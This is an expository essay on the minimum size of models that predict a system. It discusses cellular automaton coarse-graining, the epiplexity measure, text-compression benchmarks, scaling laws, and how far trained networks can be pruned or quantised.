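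Circuit size also overstates how long a program has to be, since a program can reuse instructions. Running rule 30 for 48 steps on 64 cells takes a circuit of about 6,000 gates, but these are the same two gates repeated 3,072 times.

### What coarse-graining gives up

A predictor can also save time by answering less precisely. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how far this helps with elementary automata. They grouped the cells into blocks of $N$, gave each block a single colour according to a fixed scheme $P$, and looked at the result only once every $N$ steps. The attempt succeeds if some other automaton predicts the block colours. If $f_A$ is one step of the original rule and $f_B$ one step of the new rule, the condition is

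$$P(f_A^N(a)) = f_B(P(a))$$

for every starting row $a$. One can then run the original and simplify afterwards, or simplify first and run the new rule, and get the same answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, without approximation.

They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Computing power limited the search to small blocks, so they could not tell whether larger blocks would have worked for these 16.

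*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) uses Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, as an example. A black cell is a car, and it moves right if the next cell is empty. The paper groups the cells into blocks of two and sorts the road into empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A three-colour automaton then predicts how these regions move. The concept of a jam does not appear in the original rule. Using it means the model no longer records which of a block's two cells holds the car.

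Their coarse-graining of rule 146, which produces a random-looking pattern, discards more information. It groups cells into blocks of three and colours a block black only if all three cells are black. The blocks then follow rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black. The blocks' future is easy to calculate, because a block is black after $t$ coarse steps exactly when it and the $t$ blocks on each side all started black.

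The coarse model predicts how solid black regions shrink inward from their edges, but it gives no information about the random-looking texture. It treats seven of the eight possible blocks as white. If each starting cell is set by a coin toss, the chance that a given block is black after three coarse steps is one in $2^{21}$, or about one in two million. The model's predictions are then exactly right, but they are almost always "white", which a person could have guessed without it.

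Israeli and Goldenfeld have no proof that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is irreducible, but they still found a reduction of it to rule 0, an automaton that turns every cell white in one step. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a model that records only where this sequence occurs can predict that it will be gone after the first step. They call this reduction trivial. A better example is a 14-colour automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other cellular automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in blocks of two and reduced it to a four-colour automaton in which nothing changes. The reduced version tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything more complicated. Albert and Culik left part of their rule unspecified, and the reduction depends on having the unspecified cases leave a cell unchanged.

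Some details of a system can be dropped without affecting its long-run behavior. In rule 110, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells are redundant in this sense. Removing them saves space, but the remaining automaton is as complex as before. Turning a random-looking rule, such as rule 146, into one that is easy to predict requires dropping details that do affect its long-run behavior. Changing one such detail in the starting row of rule 146 can alter cells over an ever wider area, although the coarse picture stays the same.

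Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in their 2006 paper that nearly all automata become simple at a large enough scale. The table for a large block is enormous, but a short program generates it from the original rule, so it is far from random. They conjecture that this regularity makes coarse-graining possible. As evidence, they report that about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour coarse-grained version using blocks of two cells. Only about one in 16 million random automata with the same number of colours as those blocks has such a version.

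They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists rarely ask for every detail. Their most striking examples are at two extremes of detail, and both need only small models. Exact prediction takes eight bits and a long computation, while very coarse prediction takes a short rule and almost no computation. A large predictor could be useful only between these extremes, when an observer wants more detail than the coarse picture gives but cannot run the full simulation.

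### A measure with a time limit

Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is a measure of model size for this intermediate case. It is the structural part of the best two-part code when the model has to run within a fixed time. Let $X$ be a random dataset, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that need at most $T$ steps for each of two tasks: giving the probability of any proposed dataset, and drawing a random dataset with those probabilities. The best program is

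$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible datasets. The epiplexity is $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. The bits that remain to be stated once one has the model make up the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$.

Sophistication, the older measure of structure, has no time limit, and Finzi and colleagues show that adding one does not work. A small program can take any other program as input, run it, and stop it when the time is up. Under a time-limited version of sophistication, this interpreter would count as an adequate model of every string, so every string would be rated as having almost no structure. Epiplexity avoids the problem by requiring the model to give probabilities quickly. The interpreter cannot do this, because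 finding the probability it assigns to a string would require checking a huge number of programs that might print it.

The clearest difference from Kolmogorov complexity concerns pseudorandom generators. These are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator stretches 256 bits into a billion. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is only a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited time (polynomial time, in the theorem), the output has close to a billion bits of time-bounded entropy, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. If the output has $n$ bits and the best fast test has an advantage of $\varepsilon$ over guessing, then

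$$H > n - 2 - n\varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \le c + n\varepsilon$$

If a fast model could predict the output noticeably better than chance, it would serve as a test that distinguishes the output from coin tosses, and by assumption no such test exists. The entropy $H$ is therefore nearly $n$. A model that treats the output as fair coin tosses is always available, so $S + H$ is below $n$ plus a constant, and $S$ must be very small.

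Short laws and a hard computation therefore don't always require a large predictor. If the computation completely hides the pattern, the best feasible model is a coin toss. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

### How much structure the theorems guarantee

Finzi and colleagues also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but they can guarantee only very slow growth. Their proof uses a function $F_K$ that scrambles its input with a secret $m$-bit key $K$. The output looks random to anyone without the key. The data consist of a random input followed by its scrambled version, $n$ bits in all, with $n$ about five times $m$. A program of about $n/5$ bits can store the key and predict the second part perfectly.

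The lower bound comes from counting. A short program that did well on many keys would break the scrambling, so each short program can do well on only a tiny fraction of keys. There are too few short programs to cover every key. Some keys therefore need a longer program, but the proof shows only that its length grows at least as fast as $\log n$, up to a constant factor.

For a trillion bits of data, $\log_2 n$ is about 40, so the proof excludes only models shorter than about 40 bits, while the known model takes about 200 billion. The bound is this weak partly because the proof assumes only that the chance of breaking the scrambling falls faster than any fixed power of $m$. That assumption can exclude only programs of logarithmic length, and a stronger one would let the same argument exclude longer programs. The proof also does not identify a key that needs a long program. Finzi and colleagues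 describe the guaranteed amount as very modest and far below the growth they estimate for some natural data.

The structure in this example is the key, which is as arbitrary as the numbers in a telephone directory, so the example does not show simple laws producing rich behaviour. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training transformers, the type of neural network used for language models. Their simpler method measures how much worse the network predicts each new piece of data during training than the finished network does, and adds up the differences. The sum is small if the network learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. A stricter method encodes the training process explicitly, which gives the length of an actual description of the network.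 The simpler method usually gives a figure several times larger, but both methods rank data by amount of structure in mostly the same order.

In one experiment, a network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The dataset had 100 million tokens, which are the units a transformer reads. The researchers did this for three elementary rules:

| Rule | A cell's next colour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
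|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Black if either the left cell is black, or at least one of the centre and right cells is, but not both | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Black if either the centre cell is black, or at least one of the left and right cells is, but not both | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because its 48 reversals cancel out, leaving the starting row moved 48 cells to the right. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30 but kept improving slowly on rule 54 as training went on. Rules 30 and 54 are both eight bits long, and swapping the roles of the left and centre cells turns one into the other. The length of a law is evidently a poor guide to how much a network can learn from the law's output.

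These figures depend on the networks as well as the automata. The definition of epiplexity allows any program that fits the time limit. Simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates, much less computation than even a small transformer needs to read one token. A short program that applied the rule would therefore fit the limit and predict all three automata perfectly, so all three have low epiplexity under the definition as written. Rule 30 appeared random to the networks because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which makes long chains of dependent steps hard to carry out, and because training did not lead them to the short program.

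Another experiment supports this reading. A transformer predicted the result of only eight steps of rule 30 as well as is theoretically possible, but it did persistently worse when it had to work backwards from the result to the starting row. Rule 30 may be a one-way function, easy to compute but hard to reverse, though this is also a conjecture.

### Predicting what the generator already knew

A program that produces data can start from facts that a predictor has to infer from the data. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compares this to a murder mystery. A reader has to solve the case from the evidence to predict the name the detective will announce, while the author may have chosen the murderer before writing the first page.

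They built a small version of this with rule 30. The generator takes 32 random cells, runs the rule for four steps and then hides the first $h$ of the starting cells. A network is given the remaining starting cells and has to predict the result. The result can't be predicted with certainty, because each of the $2^h$ possible hidden patterns may lead to a different one. The networks' error fell to about $h$ bits, as expected of the best possible predictor, but the computation needed to reach that error grew exponentially with $h$.

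The computation would grow this way if a network tried every hidden pattern and discarded those that did not match the cells revealed so far. Finzi and colleagues infer from the training curves that the networks do something similar, but they did not examine the networks' internal workings. The estimated epiplexity was higher when a few cells were hidden than when none were, even though the only change to the short generating program was an added instruction to delete some of its input.

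A second version of the task has an easier solution. The generator creates a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, and uses it to write a sequence of 512 symbols. The network receives the table with the probabilities for $h$ of the symbols missing. It can read the other probabilities from the table and estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it goes along. When only some of the table was missing, the networks learned both methods, first reading and later estimating. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the network received the whole table or none of it.

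The program that generated the data never estimates anything, so the networks learned a method that it does not contain. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much larger than its generator a predictor may have to be, even if the predictor has more time. With unlimited time, the difference in size would disappear, because a short program could test every possible hidden input.

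### More computing and a smaller model

Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, is a well-known example of simple laws with rich behaviour. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that never change, patterns that blink, and gliders, which are groups of five cells that move one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider in empty space can predict that it will have moved 1,000 cells diagonally after 4,000 steps, without computing the steps in between.

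An observer with enough time can apply the rule repeatedly without any notion of a glider, but one with less time has to know the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues used this difference to define emergence. They call a system epiplexity-emergent if both observers need models of about the same size to predict one step, but the one with less time needs a larger model to predict many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets bigger.

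They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition. They give only a plausibility argument that a larger board has more kinds of object worth knowing about, so the catalogue keeps growing. They add that a proof is probably difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy the behaviour.

Their evidence that such systems exist is an experiment with rule 54, which also has moving objects that collide. They compared two transformers, a direct network that had to give the final row immediately and a looped network that worked through the rows in between, so it could apply the same rule repeatedly. For each amount of computation, they then looked for the model that minimized the total length of the description of the model and its leftover error.

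The direct network did better when computing was limited. With more computing, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose, apparently because it learned to recognise more kinds of object and collision. The looped network did badly over this range because it did not have enough computing to work through all the steps. Above a certain amount of computing, it suddenly did better than the direct network. The total description and the epiplexity both dropped abruptly, probably because the looped network had found the rule itself. As with the hidden cells, these accounts of what the networks learned are interpretations of the measurements.

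The experiment is good evidence that limited computing can favour a larger model over a smaller, more accurate one. Existing large models may therefore be larger than their systems require. Somebody who had seen only the results below the threshold would have watched the best model grow with every increase in computing, and might have concluded that rule 54 needs a large model, even though the rule itself is only eight bits long.

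Finzi and colleagues consider this reversal uncommon. They expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data, at least until the amount of computing is extraordinarily high. They may well be right, but the rule 54 experiment cannot support this expectation, because its curve also rose until shortly before it fell.

### Finding a short program and running it

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a July paper that applies the idea to markets, points out that a risk model can learn from a simulator of financial crises even though the simulator is a fixed program, because the model receives only the simulated prices and has to infer the pattern from them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the paper notes, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse.

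Under Finzi and colleagues' definition, a short piece of code cannot have such a large effect. Giving an observer 1,000 bits of code can shorten the total description by only about 1,000 bits, because the observer's own program could have included the code from the start. If a large estimate falls sharply when the learner receives a short program, then the data had a small model that was fast enough to use, and the learner had failed to find it. A large estimate from a trained network therefore does not show whether such a model exists. It is evidence of how much a certain kind of learner absorbs, and at most an upper bound on the size of the model needed.

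The laws of physics would likewise be of little help in predicting a conversation, because nobody could run the simulation. Finzi and colleagues accept that a much simpler program, such as a simulation of basic physics, might reproduce natural data if computing were unlimited. But they argue that no physically possible observer could run it, so natural data have high epiplexity for all practical purposes.

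The first half of this reply is hard to dispute, given how much computation it would take to simulate a single second of water. The second half also assumes that no program is both short and fast. Such programs may exist, written in concepts that nobody has found yet, and they would need neither a simulation of every particle nor a network with billions of weights. Newton's laws provided one for the planets, whose motion they predict without simulating atoms. Nobody has proved that language or living cells lack such a program, and the existence theorem for epiplexity guarantees only a few dozen bits.

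## How much structure compression finds in text, images and games

Researchers can measure how large a model their methods produce for ordinary text, but nobody can prove that the text needs a large one. They measure the size through compression, because any method of predicting data can also be used to compress it.

### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns a predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the piece for the actual first letter, divides that piece among the possible second letters, and so on. If the first letter had a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining piece is 1/8 wide, and three binary digits can identify it. In general, a letter with probability $p$ adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A letter with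 a predicted probability of 99% adds about 0.015 bits, while one with a predicted probability of 1% adds about 6.6. The receiver runs the same predictor and makes the same divisions to recover the text.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's probabilities can be used to compress data to within a bit or two of the shortest length possible with those probabilities. Training a language model minimises this same length, so it is already a search for better compression. An ordinary compressor such as gzip can also be used to predict text, by trying each possible next letter and giving the highest probability to the one that lengthens the compressed file least.

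Shannon estimated how predictable English is in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), using a person as the predictor. He showed a reader part of a passage, asked for the next letter, and recorded how many guesses it took. With 26 letters and a space, completely unpredictable text would need about 4.75 bits per character. Shannon's bounds for English were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader could see the previous 100 characters. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006), gives the estimate as about one bit.

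Shannon could only give a range because the guesses show how a reader ranks the letters but not how probable the reader thinks each one is. Mahoney makes this point in a forum thread, *I wrote a program to filter out the junk and generate readable English*. His simulations of the guessing game suggest 0.9 to 1.1 bits, though he calls this speculative.

Shannon's figure measures only the random part of English. His model was the reader's knowledge of the language and the world, and the experiment did not measure how large that knowledge was.

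### Counting the compressor

A compressor that already contains a text can reduce it to almost nothing, so a fair test has to include the size of the program. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* adds the decompression program to the compressed file. The test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006, including the page markup. These are some of the results as of 25 March 2026:

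| Program | How it predicts | Total size |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | Finds repeated strings | 322.6 MB |
| durilca | Uses statistics of what followed the same characters earlier | 127.8 MB |
| jax-compress | Recurrent neural network | 113.4 MB |
| cmix | Mixes the predictions of many small models | 108.2 MB |
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 MB |

The Hutter Prize uses the same file but limits memory to 10 GB and running time to about 50 hours. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists a record of 110.8 MB, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024. That is about 5% smaller than the best result in July 2019, which was 116.7 MB.

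The leading program, nncp, has a decompressor of only 0.6 MB. Its network starts untrained and learns from the text as it decompresses it, so the file need not include any weights. Prize entrants have little room to store anything in advance. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, includes about 23,000 bytes of weights from earlier training.

The top result reproduces enwik9 exactly from 107.3 MB, or about 860 million bits. The structural part of the best code for this file therefore can't be larger than that, but we can't tell from the total how much is structure and how much is noise.

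Delétang and colleagues tested networks that had finished training before they were given the file. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, compressed enwik9 to 8.9% of its size, better than any program in the table. But its weights take 14 GB at two bytes each, and including them brings the total to 1,408.9% of the file's size. A transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed the file to 17.0%, or 17.7% with its weights.

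Llama 2 saves 81 MB more per billion bytes than the small transformer, so it would have to compress about 170 billion bytes of similar text to offset the size of its weights. Delétang and colleagues conclude that the size of a dataset limits how large a model can be before its parameters take up more space than they save.

The large models did learn something that applies beyond text. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. The small transformers, trained only on Wikipedia, made the photographs about twice as large. These figures exclude the models' weights, and if they were counted, Chinchilla would also do worse than PNG and FLAC on files of this size.

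The essay *hutter prize*, on Gwern Branwen's website, objects that a fixed one-gigabyte file is too small to test the kind of model that matters now. It proposes scoring predictions of future text instead. The knowledge in a large model could then improve its score, and nobody could store the answers in advance.

### How accuracy grows with size

Testing on new text also separates the model from the noise, because only the model has to be stored. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest the company ran in 2026, in which the weights and training code together had to fit in 16 MB and training could take up to ten minutes on eight H100 processors. The score was the average number of bits per byte on web text held back from training. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.22, and the best entry in the experimental track reached 1.12.

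A model of 128 million bits can predict web text to about 1.1 bits per byte. Some entries in the main competition also adapted their weights to passages they had already been scored on, so some of their information came from the test text itself.

Results for Wikipedia text cover a wider range of sizes. The first three rows and the last come from Delétang and colleagues. The 500 MB system is Nacrith, which Tacconelli (2026) tested on the first tenth of the same file.

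| Size of the weights | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 0.4 MB | 2.47 |
| 1.6 MB | 1.74 |
| 6.4 MB | 1.36 |
| About 500 MB | 0.94 |
| 14 GB | 0.71 |

The three smallest networks had an advantage because they were trained on that same first tenth, and the larger models may also have seen Wikipedia in training. Even so, the table gives a rough upper bound on how large a model of text has to be to reach each level of accuracy. The curve has no obvious bend. A ten-bit model of the bent coin is nearly perfect, but for text, accuracy was still improving at 14 GB, and each further gain required a much larger increase in size.

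### Reading a model's size from its learning curve

The size of a network's stored weights can overstate how much it has learned, so prequential coding encodes the training process instead. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the network's predictions, both sides train on that piece, and they repeat this for each remaining piece. Because their networks stay identical, the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained network.

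The total length covers both the text and the network. To estimate the network's share, one subtracts what the same text would have cost if the finished network had encoded it from the start. Finzi and colleagues write this as

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of text, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished network. On a graph of the loss (the average cost per token) against the amount of training text, this is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at its final level.

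The bent coin shows why this is reasonable. A learner that starts with no information about the coin and updates its estimate after each toss uses about ten bits more over a million tosses than a learner that was given the percentage at the start. That matches the size of the coin's model. If the coin is fair and the learner assumes a fair coin, the curve never falls and the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues give two reasons why the method is not rigorous for neural networks. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. The argument for subtracting them also assumes unlimited computing time, so it does not guarantee that a program can rebuild the network within the time limit.

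Requential coding, a stricter method than the prequential estimate, trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network. Any text typical of the teacher will do, so the sender needs only enough bits to cover the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's at each step. The noise in the text adds almost nothing. The total number of bits is the length of an actual description of the student, and it typically takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential estimate.

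### Web text, chess and small images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare text from web pages, chess games from the site Lichess, and small greyscale images. Each dataset had five billion tokens, which were single characters for the text and chess and single pixels for the images. They trained networks of up to 160 million parameters and allowed $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations for training and prediction together.

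They estimated epiplexity, the size of the best model that fits such a computing budget. Web text had the most, followed by chess and then images. Images had the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, mainly because exact pixel values are hard to predict. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three.

The chess result depends on the order in which each game is written down. One version listed the moves and then the final position, which a simple procedure can work out from the moves. The other put the final position first, so the network had to predict moves that would lead to it. A short program converts one version into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. But with enough computing, the networks' estimates of both structure and randomness were higher for the version that put the position first. With very little computing,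 the estimates were the same, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns that both versions share.

The extra structure seems to be real knowledge of chess. After some further training, networks from both versions solved chess puzzles equally well, but those first trained with the position given first were considerably better at judging which side was ahead. The measured size of a model therefore depends on what the data require it to predict, as well as on the system itself.

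Finzi and colleagues also point to AlphaZero, a program that used the rules of chess and a short learning algorithm to learn to play better than any human. Its weights hold megabytes of information, but a small program can produce them with thousands of hours of computing. This shows that some of what a network learns about chess follows from a few rules. The small program isn't a short model of the Lichess games, though, because people make mistakes and have favourite openings that the rules don't determine.

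### A trillion tokens

Larger estimates rely on scaling laws, which are formulae that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Finzi and colleagues use the form

$$\text{loss} = E + N_0^{\alpha} N^{-\alpha} + D_0^{\beta} D^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other two terms are power laws: multiplying $D$ by ten always divides the last term by the same factor.

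With unlimited computing, the network can be so large that the middle term vanishes. The area above the final loss is then

$$\int_0^{D} \left[ \left(\frac{D_0}{u}\right)^{\beta} - \left(\frac{D_0}{D}\right)^{\beta} \right] du = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, D^{1-\beta}$$

Training a network on more tokens makes its description longer but lets it encode the dataset in fewer bits. Finzi and colleagues show that the sum of the two lengths is smallest when the network trains on as many tokens as the dataset contains, so $D$ can stand for both numbers.

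For language, they take their constants from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) introduced Chinchilla. The values are $\beta = 0.285$, $D_0 = 1.49 \times 10^9$ tokens and $E = 1.69$ nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) For a trillion tokens, the structural part is

$$0.399 \times 411 \times 3.80 \times 10^8 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{10} \text{ nats}$$

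The structural part is about $9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 11 GB. The random part is $E D + D_0^{\beta} D^{1-\beta}$, or about 333 GB, so structure makes up around 3% of the total. The result is sensitive to the exponent. Rounding $\beta$ to 0.28 while keeping $D_0^{\beta}$ fixed would raise the structural part to nearly 13 GB.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the original data from a published graph and found that the 2022 formula fitted it poorly. Their own fit has $\beta = 0.366$, $D_0^{\beta} = 2{,}085$ and $E = 1.82$. For a trillion tokens it gives a structural part of about 9 GB and a random part of about 343 GB. The two fits compare as follows for other amounts of text:

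| Tokens | Loss above $E$, 2022 fit | Structure, 2022 fit | Structure, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.84 bits per token | 0.4 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 100 billion | 0.44 bits per token | 2.2 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 1 trillion | 0.23 bits per token | 11 GB | 9 GB |
| 10 trillion | 0.12 bits per token | 58 GB | 38 GB |

The fits nearly agree at 100 billion tokens, which is within the range of the original experiments, but diverge at 10 trillion, which is far outside it. Both use the prequential method, which typically gives a length several times that of an actual description, so an explicit code for such a network might take only a few gigabytes.

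The table also shows that the size depends strongly on the precision required. Under the 2022 fit, halving the loss above $E$ makes the structural part almost six times larger. If the formula held for any amount of data, the size would grow without limit as the loss approached $E$. Accepting an extra 0.84 bits per token reduces the size needed to only 0.4 GB.

The same formula gives much smaller figures for images. With the constants Finzi and colleagues list, a trillion tokens of raw pixels have between 0.2 and 0.6 GB of structure, depending on the resolution. The figure is about 1.7 GB for images that another program has first converted into codes for small patches. Finzi and colleagues think the codes help the network learn larger features, such as objects, instead of pixel noise. The conversion changes the ontology and discards detail, and the estimate excludes the size of the program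 that does it. A token also covers a different amount of material in each case, so these figures are better for ranking the kinds of data than for calculating how many times more structure one has than another.

### Two explanations of the power law

When loss falls as a power law, there is always more to learn, but each new piece of knowledge helps less. The implications for the size of the world's structure depend on why the loss falls this way.

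Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is useful in a fraction of cases proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. After $D$ tokens, the network has met that skill about $D k^{-(1+a)}$ times, up to a constant factor. If it needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, it will have learned roughly the first $D^{1/(1+a)}$ of them. The skills it has not yet learned add an error proportional to

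$$D^{-a/(1+a)}$$

This is a power law with $\beta = a/(1+a)$. The number of skills learned then grows as $D^{1-\beta}$, as does the structural part in the formula above. With the 2022 value of $\beta$, a network would learn about five times as many skills from ten times as much text.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from separate skills, each needed less often than the last, and found the power law they expected. They also grouped a language model's predictions by the changes in its weights that would improve them. Some of the groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. This supports the idea that language models learn separate skills, but it is harder to show that the frequencies of those skills in real text fall in the required way.

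Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, need no separate skills. They assume that the data vary smoothly in $d$ independent directions and that the network divides this space into small regions, with a simple approximation in each. With $N$ parameters, it can afford about $N$ regions, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If the network fits a straight piece in every region, its error is proportional to the square of the width. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as

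$$N^{-4/d}$$

The more dimensions the data have, the more regions it takes to make every region smaller, and the more slowly the loss falls. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training student networks to imitate teacher networks with random weights, which let them vary $d$. The exponents were close to the prediction. They also examined image classifiers and language models, where the dimension is harder to measure. The 2022 exponent for parameters, $\alpha = 0.339$, would imply about 12 dimensions for text, and an exponent of 0.076 from an earlier study of language models more than 50.

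This experiment shows the risk of inferring how large an accurate model must be from a learning curve. A computer normally draws random weights with a pseudorandom generator, so a short program and a seed can recreate the teacher exactly. The students' loss still followed a power law, because they were approximating the teacher piece by piece and had no access to the program. Text could also have a short description that a network has no way to find, even if the network's loss follows a similar curve.

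### Are the figures only about neural networks?

The broader objection is that every figure here is either an upper bound or a heuristic estimate, and most come from neural networks that learn by gradual adjustment. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture and one training method among their sources of error. They expect such errors to have little effect on the ranking of datasets, and the large gaps between text and images make this plausible. But even if the ranking is correct, the absolute sizes could all be far too large.

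One possible reply is that quite different methods reach similar totals on enwik9. In Mahoney's table, the totals for a transformer, a recurrent network and a mixture of many small models are within 6% of each other. The total for durilca, which uses no neural network, is only 19% larger than the leader's. If a much shorter model of Wikipedia were easy to find, one of these methods might have produced it.

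This reply is only partly convincing, because the programs in the table all learn statistics from the same text as they read it, and the best ones borrow ideas from each other. Part of each total is also noise that no model can remove, so two programs could have similar totals even if one had a much smaller model than the other.

A better reply starts from facts that can't be worked out from other facts. A person's birthday takes about 8.5 bits to state, and almost nothing else about the person predicts it. A model that can give the birthdays of a million people therefore needs about 8.5 million bits, or around 1 MB, by the same counting argument as for the telephone directory. This applies to any learner and any ontology. If text contains a long tail of increasingly rare facts like these, a model that can give more of them has to be larger.

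The argument supports a large minimum model size only for some questions. If a birthday appears once in a dataset, putting it in the model saves nothing, because it takes as many bits there as in the random part. Including it saves bits only from the second appearance. A longer dataset repeats more facts and so justifies a larger model, which fits the growth in the table. But predicting text well on average requires few of the rare facts, since each affects only a tiny fraction of the tokens. Answering questions about all of them is a much stricter requirement.

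Not everything in the long tail has to be stored separately. A network might learn the products of large numbers one at a time, starting with the common ones, and its learning curve would look much like that of a network memorising birthdays. A short rule for multiplication would replace all of those products, but the birthdays would still have to be stored individually. The long tail is therefore evidence of intrinsic size only to the extent that its facts are independent of each other.

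At 8.5 bits each, a minimum of a billion bits would take nearly 120 million independent facts. Accounting for the whole 11 GB would take about ten billion, or one for every hundred tokens of the dataset. It is easy to believe that a model needs 120 million facts to answer questions about everything people have written down, but much more doubtful that it needs ten billion. The learning curve cannot settle whether it does, because it does not distinguish birthdays from products.

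## How far trained neural networks can be made smaller

The size of a trained network is an upper bound on how large an equally accurate model of the same system has to be, but a smaller model may be enough. Developers choose a network's size before training, and they favor large networks partly because these are easier to train well, so some of the finished weights may be unnecessary. One way to find out is to shrink the network and measure how much worse it predicts.

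If a network can be shrunk to half its size and still predict just as well, the task needs at most half the original size. A failed attempt doesn't show that the task needs the larger size, because a better method of shrinking might have worked. For example, removing or rounding off weights would soon spoil Sharma and Kaplan's random teacher networks, although a short program can recreate them exactly.

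### Removing weights and rounding them

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The simplest method removes the weights closest to zero, then trains the network further so the remaining weights can adjust. SparseGPT, a pruning method from 2023, removed 60% of the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, with negligible loss of accuracy and no further training.

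Pruning saves a slightly smaller share of the bits than of the weights, because the description must also include the positions of the remaining weights. At 16 bits per weight, the remaining 40% take 6.4 bits per original weight, and their positions add about one more bit. The pruned network therefore needs about 46% of the original bits.

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on facts about invented people and then rounded the 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits. The networks kept practically all the facts at 8 bits, even when training could add no more, but only about a third at 4 bits. A 4-bit network would need almost three times as many weights to hold the same facts, so it would take up more memory than the 8-bit one.

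The minimum may be lower than 8 bits per weight, because Allen-Zhu and Li used only one rounding method and applied it only after training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions work in which language models kept much of their usefulness at less than two bits per parameter. Those models may have had more unused capacity, or the methods used on them may have been better.

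### Training in a few random directions

A third approach restricts the network before training starts. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), by Li and colleagues, starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and lets training move them only along $d$ fixed random directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all $D$ weights, $P$ is a random matrix with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Training adjusts only $z$. A random seed can regenerate both the starting weights $\theta_0$ and $P$, so a full description of the trained network needs only the seed, a short program and the $d$ numbers in $z$. The problem's intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ for which training only $z$ works about as well as ordinary training.

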